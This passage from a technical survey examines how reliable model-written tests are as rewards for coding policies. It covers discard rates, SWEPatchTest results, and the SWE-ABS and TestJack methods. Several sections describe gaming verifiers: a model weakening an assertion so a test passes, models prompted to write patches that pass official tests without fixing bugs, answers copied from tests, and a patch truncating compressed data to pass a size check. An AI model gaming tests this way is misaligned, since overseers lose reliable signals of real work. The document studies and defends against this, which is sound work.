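
The 39% for Zeng and colleagues comes from their test counts before and after filtering. It includes some tests that passed but that they removed because fewer than five passing tests remained for the question. They dropped 36,857 questions, each with at most four passing tests, so they lost at most about 147,000 passing tests this way. The share of tests that failed the reference program is therefore between 32% and 39%.

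He et al. explain most of their losses. They had no correct reference program for 6.62% of problems and never got a valid input for another 3.72%. A further 5.85% lost all their outputs because the reference programs disagreed, and other causes account for the remaining 1.9%.

Fu and colleagues don't state what share of tests the check discarded, but their dataset went from 28,315 problems to 27,965, with an average of 86 tests each. That small loss is hard to reconcile with their finding that only about 80% of problems met the requirements after two rounds of corrections, and few more did in the third. Perhaps a problem could stay in the dataset with fewer good tests than intended.

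*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repairs repository bugs without seeing the gold patch, so it has no reference to check its tests against. A model writes ten test scripts for each issue, and the system scores a patch by the share of scripts it passes. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that some scripts may be wrong. If a patch doesn't pass all ten, the system rewrites its description of the task, repairs the scripts and tries again, normally for up to four rounds. It then uses the description that scored best.

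### The audit that discarded 62%

The highest rate in the table, 61.9%, comes from Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 had written patches that passed the official tests without properly fixing the bug, and then wrote new tests to block those patches. Each new test first had to pass on the gold patch. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed, three stopped with an error, and the runner skipped three. The rate counts only the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed. Counting errors and skips as failures, as Rajan now recommends, raises it to 64%.

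The sample is small, and Sonnet 4 is an old model. If the 105 results were independent, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. But the tests came from only 11 tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The tests were also unusually hard to write. Normally a test passes the reference check if it describes any correct behaviour, however obvious. Here Sonnet 4 had to find a case that a particular wrong patch handled incorrectly and state the right answer for it. A model told to write a failing test can easily write one that fails on everything, including the correct fix.

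Three of the 11 tasks should not have been in the sample, because their supposedly wrong patches were equivalent to the gold patch. A test that rejects such a patch has to fail on the gold patch too. In an earlier run without the gold-patch check, two of the six failing tests that Rajan examined targeted patches like this. It is unclear how much this affected the 61.9%, because the mix-up of patch files had replaced nearly all the targets by then.

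Even so, the high failure rate is probably real. In the earlier run, a language model judged which tests would block their targets. Running the tests could confirm or refute 19 of its favourable verdicts, and in 14 of these the test failed on the gold patch.

The 40 tests that passed on the gold patch had met only one of the check's two requirements, since a test must also fail on the wrong patch. Over three runs that used the gold-patch check, executing the tests could confirm or refute 42 of the judge's favourable verdicts. In 16 of those cases, the test passed on both patches. If the same proportion held for all 40 tests, only about 24% of the original tests would meet both requirements. Tests that the judge didn't endorse would probably do worse.

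Rajan later ran a similar process on 324 wrong patches from the training data of a coding agent. For 290 of them, at least one new test passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch. The other 34 are the 10.5% in the table. A patch counts as a success if any of the tests written for it works, so most of the tests could still have been bad, even though 10.5% is far lower than 61.9%.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

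Discard rates vary widely across problem sets and models. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 19% of GPT-4o's tests failed or crashed on HumanEval+, 28% on a set of LeetCode problems and 34% on MBPP+. On MBPP+, the rate ranged from 16% for their own small model to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models could see the code they were testing, which makes the right answer easier to predict than it is from a bug report.

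The discard rate also depends on what counts as one test. Shi and colleagues have each model write a test class, which typically contains several assertions, and they report a discard rate of 43% for Qwen3-32B on MBPP+. Zhu and colleagues report 20% for the smaller Qwen3-14B on the same benchmark. The gap is more likely to come from differences in the prompts and in the number of assertions per test than from the larger model being twice as bad at writing tests. Qwen3-32B put about seven assertions in each class, and any one of them could make the class fail.

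Retries can increase the share of tests discarded while reducing the share of tasks left without a valid test. Suppose a pipeline needs one valid test for each of two tasks, and each attempt has a 90% chance of being valid on the easy task and a 20% chance on the hard one. With one attempt at each, the check discards 45% of the tests on average. If the model retries until both tasks have a valid test, it needs on average about 1.1 attempts on the easy task and five on the hard one, so the check discards about 67% of the tests but the pipeline keeps both tasks. Rajan's pipeline retried after a failure, so difficult tasks may have contributed more than their share of the 65 failed tests.

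Much of the selection can also happen before the discard rate is measured. He and colleagues collected 47,100 problems, then removed 14,600 that had no reference solution or didn't use standard input and output. Their 18.1% loss is a share of the problems that remained. In total, they lost about 44% of the original collection. Fu and colleagues likewise measured their 1.2% loss after requiring two reference solutions that passed the existing tests.

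Test-generation tools may also filter their own tests. Filippelli and colleagues got about half as many tests from AssertFlip as from OpenHands. AssertFlip first needs a test that passes on the buggy code, so it may produce nothing for a difficult bug. A discard rate based only on finished tests leaves those bugs out.

### From single tests to whole suites

Rajan's 40 valid tests out of 105 are 38%. If every test has a 38% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that a whole suite of n tests is valid is

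$$0.38^n$$

The chance that all five tests in a suite are valid is about 0.8%. A pipeline that discarded every suite with an invalid test would need to generate 126 suites on average, or about 630 tests, to get one valid suite. If it checked each test separately and kept the valid ones, it would need about 13 tests to get five. This is why pipelines usually filter test by test.

The same approach makes sense with a much better test writer. If 90% of tests are valid, a suite of 20 is wholly valid only 12% of the time, and a suite of ten 35% of the time. Kuang and colleagues need a fallback because a correct patch would usually fail at least one of ten scripts of that quality.

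By the same calculation, a pipeline could discard 62% of its five-test suites for having at least one invalid test even if only about 18% of the individual tests were invalid. Rajan's 38% is therefore not directly comparable with the SWEPatchTest figures, where 33% to 68% of suites passed on the reference patch.

Real tests are not independent, however. Zeng and colleagues started with about 18 tests per question and kept 61% of them. They were left with fewer than five tests for 30% of questions, compared with the roughly one in a thousand expected if each test had an independent 61% chance of surviving.

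The failures cluster because one mistake, such as a misunderstood question or a wrong reference program, can ruin most of a question's tests. If the surviving questions started with an average number of tests, they lost only about 13% of them, and roughly three quarters of all removed tests belonged to questions that were dropped. At a 38% validity rate, the share of five-test suites that are wholly valid would be between 0.8% and 38%, depending on how strongly the failures are correlated.

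### What the training set loses

Hard tasks are the most likely to drop out of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues use a model to write the reference programs, and it is more likely to get a hard task wrong, which may cause the task to be discarded. A perfect reference wouldn't entirely solve this, because the test writer is also more likely to misunderstand a hard task.

The losses in contest problems probably follow a similar pattern. Valid inputs are harder to generate for a problem with complicated rules, and two correct programs may disagree when a problem has several right answers. He et al. don't break down their failures by difficulty, so this is only a plausible explanation for some of them.

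Developers often filter the tasks again before training. Fu and colleagues ran the policy several times on each task and removed those it never solved. This saves computing time because a group of attempts that all score zero provides no learning signal under GRPO-style training. But the policy can also score zero because a task's test is wrong, so the filter removes these tasks along with those that are too hard.

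For their reinforcement learning runs, Zeng and colleagues kept only the quarter of their questions with low average pass rates and high variance. This restores some of the difficulty that the filter removed, but it may also increase the proportion of bad tests, because a wrong test that survived the filter lowers the pass rate of correct programs.

Within each task, the check tends to discard a larger share of the hard tests than of the easy ones. A model can easily predict that `page_count(9, 3)` is 3, but it may get the division wrong for `page_count(1000003, 17)`. Suppose a suite has ten easy tests, of which 95% have the right expected answer, and ten hard ones, of which 40% do. After the reference check, about 9.5 easy tests and 4 hard ones remain, so the share of hard tests falls from 50% to 30%. Computing the expected answers from the reference avoids this loss, provided the reference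 is right.

Retrying until a test passes makes it easier to overlook that the check favors trivial tests. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are trivial tests, which pass the reference check 95% of the time, and the rest are demanding tests, which pass 30% of the time. Trivial tests will then make up 44% of those accepted. Filtering without retries gives the same proportion but leaves a visibly shorter suite. With retries, the suite reaches its full size, so the test count doesn't show that the mix has changed.

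A model that is given the reason its test failed can also make the test pass by weakening the assertion. If it wrongly asserted that `page_count(10, 3)` is 5, it might replace that assertion with `page_count(10, 3) > 0`. The new test passes on both the reference and the buggy `n // k`. A bug check on the whole suite won't remove this test if another test already catches the bug.

Training a model to write tests that pass can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues first gave their model a penalty for wrong tests and a reward for valid ones equal to the share of the code's branches they ran. A branch is one of the alternative paths a program can take, such as the two sides of an `if` statement. The model favoured ordinary cases and neglected boundary conditions. They then replaced the coverage c, a number from 0 to 1, with

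$$\frac{e^{\alpha c}-1}{e^{\alpha}-1}$$

A larger α makes the last few branches worth more. With α = 3, a test that runs half the branches earns only 18% of the full reward. On MBPP+, this change raised branch coverage from 90% to 97%, and the share of valid tests rose slightly, from 69% to 71%.

### Why a low discard rate proves little

A test that checks only whether `page_count(9, 3)` returns a number will always pass the reference check. A model could write thousands of such tests and none would be discarded. Discard rates for contest problems are low partly because most contest pipelines take the expected outputs from the reference, so the reference always passes.

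A model can also lower its discard rate by writing shorter tests. On the LeetCode problems, 75.5% of the test classes from the model that Shi and colleagues trained were valid, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4o. But the trained model wrote an average of 2.84 assertions per class and GPT-4o wrote 5.77. If a class is valid only when all its assertions are right, and their mistakes are independent, a class with a assertions passes with probability

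$$r^a$$

where r is the chance that a single assertion is right. By this rough estimate, r is about 91% for the trained model and 94% for GPT-4o. The model with the lower discard rate may therefore be slightly worse at predicting answers. Shi and colleagues themselves suggest that it writes few assertions because each extra one risks a failure. Its tests are still useful, since they ran 92% of the branches compared with 84% for GPT-4o's.

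He and colleagues give the clearest example of valid but weak tests. They tried using only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Among programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, 92% of the correct ones passed, so few of the tests could have been wrong. But only 42% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding the larger and more targeted inputs raised that figure to 79%, while the share of correct programs that passed fell by less than one percentage point.

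## Errors left in tests that pass the check

A test suite that passes the two-sided check must then grade every program the policy writes. Its residual error consists of the correct programs it rejects and the incorrect ones it accepts. Measuring this error requires many programs reliably labeled as correct or incorrect.

### Trying suites on thousands of patches

Lu and colleagues collected the necessary patches for SWEPatchTest, their October 2026 benchmark of test-writing agents. Its 619 repository tasks cover ten programming languages, with 342 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 167 from SWE-bench Multilingual, and 110 from DeepSWE, a set of longer engineering tasks. They ran each task's official tests on patches that coding agents had written with 23 models, and classified a patch as correct if it passed and incorrect if it failed. After removing near-copies and keeping at most 128 patches of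 each kind per task, they had 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones, an average of about 45 and 89 per task.

Twelve agents then each wrote a test suite for every task, and Lu and colleagues ran each suite on the buggy version, the reference patch and all the other patches for that task. The table shows results for six of the agents. A suite counts in the last column only if it passes the two-sided check, accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one.

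| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that pass the two-sided check | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Suites without any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 7.11% |
| Kimi-K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 61.68% | 84.69% | 5.17% |
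| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 53.55% | 85.36% | 3.72% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote the most suites without any error, although its small lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. Its suites passed the two-sided check on 367 tasks, so a pipeline would have kept them, but only 57 of them (about 16%) made no errors on the pool. For the other models in the table, this share is between 10% and 18%.

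The last column is a very strict measure, because one mistake on about 133 patches disqualifies a suite. A suite with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each patch would judge all 133 correctly only 26% of the time, though it would still be very useful as a reward. The actual error rates are far above 1%. GPT-5.6-sol's suites accepted only half of the correct patches on average, so false rejects were their most common error.

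Those averages include suites that failed the two-sided check, which a pipeline would discard. A suite that fails on every program still gets a perfect score for rejecting incorrect patches. For example, 49% of Kimi-K3's suites rejected every incorrect patch, but only 33% passed the check, so at least 16% had a perfect rejection score and were unusable.

The SWE-bench Multilingual tasks give a better idea of the suites that a pipeline would keep, because 87% of the suites GPT-5.6-sol wrote for them passed the check. Overall, its suites for these tasks accepted 79% of the correct patches and rejected 83% of the incorrect ones. Depending on how many of the errors came from the discarded suites, the remaining suites must have rejected between 9% and 24% of the correct patches and accepted between 6% and 20% of the incorrect ones. About 18% of the suites that passed the check had no errors.

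The same model did much worse on DeepSWE. Its suites passed the check on 38% of tasks and accepted 34% of the correct patches, although they rejected 97% of the incorrect ones. Lu and colleagues warn that the three sources differ in their issues and in the patches collected for them, so the length of the DeepSWE tasks may not explain the worse results.

### A suite that makes both kinds of error

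The Caddy web server has a setting called `default_bind`, which lists the network addresses it should use. In one SWEPatchTest task, the server can't start if the list contains more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a suite for this task that passes the two-sided check.

The suite ignores the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepts a patch labelled incorrect. It also rejects a patch labelled correct because it requires an error message when `default_bind` is empty, which the official tests do not require. Across all patches for this task, the suite accepted 49.1% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones.

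The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting, so the test for an empty setting is overspecified. It is less clear that the suite was wrong to ignore the order, since the official tests check something the report doesn't specify. Lu and colleagues point out that interpreting such a disagreement requires reading the bug report as well as the official tests.

Correct patches can also differ greatly from the reference. In a task from the database Redis, a script turned a large number into scientific notation, which another command couldn't read. One correct patch changes how scripts format numbers, and another changes a separate conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches. A test that requires a call to a particular internal function might accept only one. If the reference calls that function, both tests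 pass the reference check.

### Hard tasks and imperfect labels

SWEPatchTest leaves out easy tasks. An audit of the official tests reduced the original 1,144 tasks to 849, and Lu and colleagues then removed another 230, mainly because a panel of test-writing agents had consistently reproduced the bug. In a pipeline for ordinary repository bugs, more suites should therefore pass the check, and they will probably contain fewer errors. The panel also included some of the model families later evaluated on the benchmark, which may have made the remaining tasks harder for those families.

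Patches are labeled using the official tests, so a patch with a bug those tests miss can end up in the correct pool. A generated suite that rightly rejects that patch then loses credit. The audit removed tasks with weak official tests, which should have made this less common, but it could not cover every patch. The generated suites may therefore be somewhat better than their scores indicate.

### How many rewards go to correct programs

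A developer who uses a test suite as a reward needs to know what share of the rewards goes to correct programs. This depends on the policy as well as on the tests. Let q be the share of the policy's programs that are correct, a the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and b the share of incorrect programs that they accept. The share of rewards that are deserved is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

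For GPT-5.6-sol's suites on all 619 tasks, a is 50.2% and b is at most 11.4%, since that figure includes runs without a usable verdict. The table shows the share of deserved rewards for three policies, using the averages for all tasks and then for the Multilingual tasks alone.

| Share of the policy's programs that are correct | Deserved rewards, all tasks | Deserved rewards, Multilingual tasks |
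|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 82% |
| 20% | 52% | 53% |
| 5% | 19% | 19% |

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs and 50 are correct. The tests accept about 25 of those 50. They also accept about 109 of the 950 incorrect programs, so only about 25 of the 134 rewards go to correct programs. The tests reject nearly nine out of ten incorrect programs, but incorrect programs outnumber correct ones 19 to 1.

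The same calculation is easier with odds. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by a/b, which is about 4.4 here. If a policy is right 20% of the time, the odds that one of its programs is correct are 1 to 4, and they rise to about 1.1 to 1 for programs that pass. If a policy is right less than about 18% of the time, most of its rewards go to incorrect programs.

These averages again include suites that failed the two-sided check. If those suites all rejected every patch, removing them would raise a and b by the same factor and leave the share of deserved rewards unchanged. Removing them would raise that share if many of them missed the bug and accepted incorrect patches. Few suites failed on the Multilingual tasks, so the possible range for the share is narrower there. With a policy that is right 20% of the time, between 49% and 80% of the rewards from the suites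 that passed would be deserved.

When a policy is usually wrong, the choice of test writer should depend heavily on false accepts. Claude Opus 4.8 looks like the most balanced writer in SWEPatchTest, since its suites accepted 76% of the correct patches and rejected 74% of the incorrect ones. But for a policy that is right 20% of the time, only 42% of the rewards from its suites would go to correct patches, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.8's suites would reward more of the correct patches, but also many more of the incorrect ones.

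All these estimates assume that the policy's mistakes resemble those in the pool. A small model might make cruder mistakes that are easier to reject. The estimates also treat every task alike, although a policy is right more often on some tasks than on others, and the tests for the tasks it usually gets right may be better or worse than average.

### Precision and recall on contest problems

He and colleagues measured the precision of HardTestGen's tests, which is the share of passing programs that are correct, and their recall, which is the share of correct programs that pass. They took 1,253 problems from AtCoder and Codeforces and had three language models write ten programs for each. They also collected ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. To determine which programs were correct, they ran AtCoder's official tests on the AtCoder programs and used Codeforces' own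 verdicts for the rest.

The table shows the results by difficulty for two of the models and the human programmers. The levels come from Luogu, where level 1 is for beginners and level 7 is about as hard as a national olympiad.

| Difficulty | 7B Qwen2.5 coder: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall | Humans: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 98% | 99% / 99% | 93% / 94% |
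| 2 | 95% / 98% | 97% / 98% | 85% / 95% |
| 3 | 71% / 75% | 94% / 93% | 74% / 94% |
| 4 and above | 56% / 95% | 82% / 96% | 64% / 89% |

HardTestGen's tests have at least 89% recall in all but one case, so they rarely reject correct programs. GPT-5.6-sol's repository tests have only 50% recall, even though HardTestGen used the far older GPT-4o. High recall is easier to achieve on contest problems because their descriptions are precise and human-written reference solutions supply the expected outputs.

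Precision falls sharply on hard problems, especially for the weakest model. The small Qwen model's precision averages 79% when the four difficulty groups are weighted equally, but it ranges from 95% down to 56% on the hardest group, where almost half of the programs that pass are wrong. On that group, the older TACO tests have a precision of only 18% for the same model, so better tests make the most difference on the hardest problems.

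Much of the gap between the two models could come from how often each writes correct programs. Suppose a suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones. Its precision is 83% for a model that is right 20% of the time, but 50% for one that is right 5% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that the precision measured on a strong model will hold for a weak policy.

Among the incorrect programs, 30.0% of those written by the three models ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of those written by humans. Many of these slow programs would pass a test suite containing only small inputs. He et al. think this explains why their larger inputs improve precision more for model-written programs than for human-written ones.

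### Wrong patches that official tests accept

Errors also remain in human-written tests that pass the two-sided check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches from three coding agents. All the patches had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other test files, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something that the reference patch did not. This source of false accepts is easy to remove because the tests already exist. A developer would only have to leave out tests unrelated to whether the program works, such as checks for trailing spaces.

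PatchDiff is a tool for finding mistakes that the existing tests miss. It gives a language model both the generated patch and the reference patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff runs each new test 20 times on both patches to remove unreliable ones. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 patches.

A generated patch can differ from the reference patch without being wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed and concluded that 22 were wrong and four were right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, usually because the issue didn't specify what should happen. One such patch lets users save and reload a Matplotlib figure, but the reloaded figure lacks a drawing canvas. The reference patch keeps the canvas available, and the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

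From this sample and the failures on existing tests, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Half of the 22 clearly wrong patches passed every existing test in the project.

In one of these cases, the mathematics library SymPy failed to create a point when automatic evaluation was switched off, because it misclassified the coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off. This made the example in the issue work, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. None of the official tests could detect this error.

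### Wrong fixes in released training data

Rajan looked for the same kind of error in patches that developers had used for training. Several groups have published recorded attempts by coding agents, keeping only those whose patch passed the task's tests. The tests therefore determined which patches a model would learn from, much as a reward does.

Rajan recovered 3,973 patches from the 5,016 attempts in SWE-smith's published set, and 280 of them were identical to the reference. From the rest, Rajan chose one patch per task in 12 repositories. For each patch, a language model wrote a short script that called the changed code on several inputs, and Rajan ran the script on the patch and on the reference. Of the 873 patches with a usable result, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes.

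Claude Opus 5.5 then read the evidence for those 169 patches (19.4% of the 873) and judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order and formatting of results. In one of the patches judged wrong, a program that should have loaded 589 tools for reading programming languages loaded only 400.

Rajan applied the same method to R2E-Gym's training data and a similar one to Open-SWE-Traces, a set from NVIDIA.

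| Training data | Patches with a usable result | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

The first two percentages exclude patches identical to the reference, so they slightly overstate the share of all rewarded patches that are wrong. If the 12 repositories are typical, the share for SWE-smith is about 6.4%. A later search of the remaining attempts, using different models, brought the total to 324 wrong patches, or 6.5% of the whole set.

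No person labelled any of these patches. A second model reviewed the SWE-smith cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had called wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. All the reviewers were Claude models, which may make the same mistakes. The scripts can also miss a bug because each one tries only a few inputs.

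The 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces comes from the broadest sample, with 229 repositories, but Rajan calls it a lower bound. Rajan didn't review eight further cases that only one of the two screening models had marked wrong. Counting all eight would raise the rate to 4.4%. Seven of the nine confirmed cases were incomplete fixes or broke something else. In the other two, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developers had made at the same time, so a patch that did nothing about the issue could still earn the full reward.

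Well over 90% of the rewarded patches in these results seem to have been correct, compared with 52% in the SWEPatchTest calculation. The gap may be partly because tests from the original projects are stronger than generated ones, and partly because SWEPatchTest leaves out the easy tasks. The agents that produced the training data may also have been right more often. For example, if tests accepted every correct patch and 7% of incorrect ones, 93% of the rewarded patches would be correct if half the attempts were correct, but 78% if only a fifth were.

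The training sets contain only patches that passed, so they can't be used to measure how many correct patches the tests rejected. But in 15 of the 91 harmless SWE-smith cases, the agent's patch followed the written issue more closely than the reference did, which suggests that the references are not always the best standard. A test based on the reference's behaviour could have rejected the better patch.

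### Looking for wrong patches on purpose

A training set contains the mistakes that one group of agents made, and a policy trained to earn rewards may find others. Rajan therefore asked language models to write patches that pass the official tests without solving the issue. The experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared every passing patch with the reference.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same in both cases, so such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker was used.

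Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a policy would not see in training. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. The definition of a wrong patch is also broad, since it includes every patch that differs from the reference on any input that Rajan's scripts try. When Sonnet 5.5 saw the 30 lines, only 21.8% of the tasks had a passing patch that differed from the reference on an input stated in the issue.

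An earlier version of the audit gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it still counted the three tasks whose only passing patches were equivalent to the reference. Such patches were more common when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference. They made up 31% of its passing patches, perhaps because fixing a small bug is the easiest way to pass the tests.

These percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't show how many rewards would go to wrong patches. On DeepSWE, a single round of attacks found a wrong patch that passed the tests for nine of 112 tasks (8.0%). But among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models that had attempted the benchmark normally, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

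The 0.9% depends on a strict definition, which required a difference on something the instructions state and then three unfavourable verdicts from language models. Another audit, TestJack, wrote new tests for passing DeepSWE attempts and rejected 43.5% of them. The audits used different models and attempts, but the gap is too large to ignore. TestJack keeps a new test if the reference patch passes it, and SWEPatchTest shows that such tests can still reject many correct patches. Some of the attempts TestJack rejected may therefore be correct, while Rajan's method probably misses some wrong patches.

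Even extensive repairs can leave tests that accept wrong patches. Engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan's attacks still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Correct work that official tests reject

False rejects are harder to find because people have little reason to inspect a patch that failed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault the engineers reported.

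The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected many working patches. These tests had already met the fail-to-pass condition and passed an earlier human review. OpenAI says that three experts read each of 1,699 tasks in that review before the company chose 500 for the benchmark.

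The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI chose, which o3 kept failing. An unfair test is one reason a capable model would fail, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound. By the same reasoning, tests that demand particular details affect at least 10% of the benchmark.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, which was meant to be an improvement, and found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Overly strict tests, which reject correct work, were one of four types of fault, so they may affect well under 30% of the tasks.

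SWE-bench Pro supplied more than half of the SWEPatchTest tasks, along with the labels for their patches. Lu and colleagues' audit had removed 270 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which may include many that OpenAI considers broken. But the two audits used different criteria, so some overly strict tests could remain. In that case, a few working patches are labeled incorrect, and a generated suite that correctly accepts them loses credit. The true share of deserved rewards would then be somewhat higher than the 52% calculated from those labels.

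## Tightening the check

The two-sided check runs every test on one correct program and one wrong one. The most direct way to tighten it is to add more programs of both kinds. Additional correct programs expose overspecified tests, which cause false rejects, and additional wrong programs expose gaps in the tests, which cause false accepts. Closing a gap can introduce new false rejects, because the test added to close it may itself be overspecified.

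### Trying tests on several correct programs

Suppose an overspecified test rejects a share f of the correct programs that a policy might write. If a developer tries it on m correct programs written independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

A test that rejects 30% of correct programs has an 83% chance of being caught when checked against five correct programs, and a 97% chance with ten. A test that rejects only 5% has a 60% chance of going undetected with ten programs, but it does much less harm.

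Contest problems often have plenty of accepted submissions, so this remedy needs little more than computing time. A repository bug usually has only one merged fix. The best substitute is a set of patches written by coding agents that passed the official tests, but a few of those will be wrong. If 5% are wrong, a set of ten includes at least one wrong patch 40% of the time. Deleting every test that any of the ten fails would then remove the tests that catch the wrong patch's bug. It is safer to inspect a test by hand if one patch fails it, and to delete tests automatically only if most of the patches fail them.

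Rewriting the reference solution takes less effort than finding independent programs, but it exposes fewer bad tests. For example, a test might require `page_count(10, 0)` to raise a `ZeroDivisionError`, even though the task description doesn't mention that error. The rewrite `(n + k - 1) // k` raises the same error as the reference, so it passes the test. A programmer working from the task description might check for k = 0 and raise a `ValueError`, and that program would fail the test and expose the unstated requirement.

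### Variants of the fix in SWE-ABS

Yu and colleagues' SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, addresses both errors. In its first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the official tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for new tests that are tied too closely to the gold patch and loosens them. One such test, for the astronomy library Astropy, required the exact wording of an error message. The loosened version requires only that the message contain "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of two columns. A correct patch whose message said that a required column was missing would still fail. Finally, the stage adds tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests don't run.

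In the second stage, the model writes up to two variants of the gold patch for each task. Its aim is a subtle bug that the original tests miss. Three model votes decide whether each variant is wrong or equivalent to the gold patch, and on a sample of 100 variants the result agreed with a human's judgement 98% of the time. The system then runs the tests on every variant and acts on two kinds of surprise:

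- If an equivalent variant fails, the tests that rejected it are probably overspecified, and a model loosens them.
- If a wrong variant passes, the tests have a gap, and a model writes a test that passes on the gold patch and fails on the variant.

One wrong variant involved a file format in which the word "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks missing data. The variant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and none of the existing tests included "No".

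The equivalent variants are less useful because they are the model's failed attempts to write incorrect ones. In an example from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model described the bug it meant to plant but changed only a comment. A variant like that behaves exactly like the gold patch, even in situations the task leaves open, so it can't expose a test that is too strict in those situations.

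This may be why many overspecified tests survived both stages. Yu and colleagues inspected the results by hand, found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%), and corrected them manually. In one task, a pytest bug caused a crash when the program displayed certain values. The gold patch happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required at most 42, although the issue sets no limit.

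The corrected suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or about 20%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Leaving out the 53 tasks whose tests needed correction by hand, instead of correcting them, reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683. Those tasks are 11% of the total but account for about 23% of the rejections, so any mistake in the corrections would matter a good deal.

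Most of the rejected patches seem to be wrong. Yu and colleagues analysed 100 of them and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one Django task, a "Save as new" button should appear for users with permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change records, and the original tests never tried a user who could add records but not change them.

Most of the benefit came from the first batch of generated tests, which rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not been run raised this to 198, and adding the variants raised it to 251. A developer could therefore get about three quarters of the benefit by asking a strong model for more tests and running them on the gold patch. The full procedure is also inexpensive, at an average of $2.50 per task, and takes 18.5 minutes on average.

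### Writing tests after seeing the attempts

SWE-ABS relies on guesses about what mistakes agents will make. The alternative is to look for wrong programs among those that have already passed, and write tests to reject them. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for coding benchmarks.

For each passing program, an auditing agent prepares three copies of the repository: one with that program's changes, one with the reference solution and one with no changes. It splits the task description into requirements, notes which of them the official tests cover, and looks for any that the program might violate. It also looks for code that the official tests never run and for signs of cheating, such as answers copied from the tests. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the program.

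A second agent then reads the test and decides whether the task description requires the behaviour it tests. The agent is not allowed to use the reference, because the reference includes choices that the description leaves open. The program loses its pass only if it fails a test that the second agent accepts.

One faulty official test was for a task that required one compressed snapshot to be smaller than another. The test compared only the lengths, so a program passed by cutting the end off the compressed data, which left it unreadable. A better test decompresses the result and checks its contents.

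Requirements that the description implies but doesn't state are harder to handle. TestJack counts how many models skip each one, where a model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing programs fail the test for it. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, TestJack attributes the failures to the description and still counts the programs as passing. This rule is sensible, but it can also excuse a real mistake that most models make.

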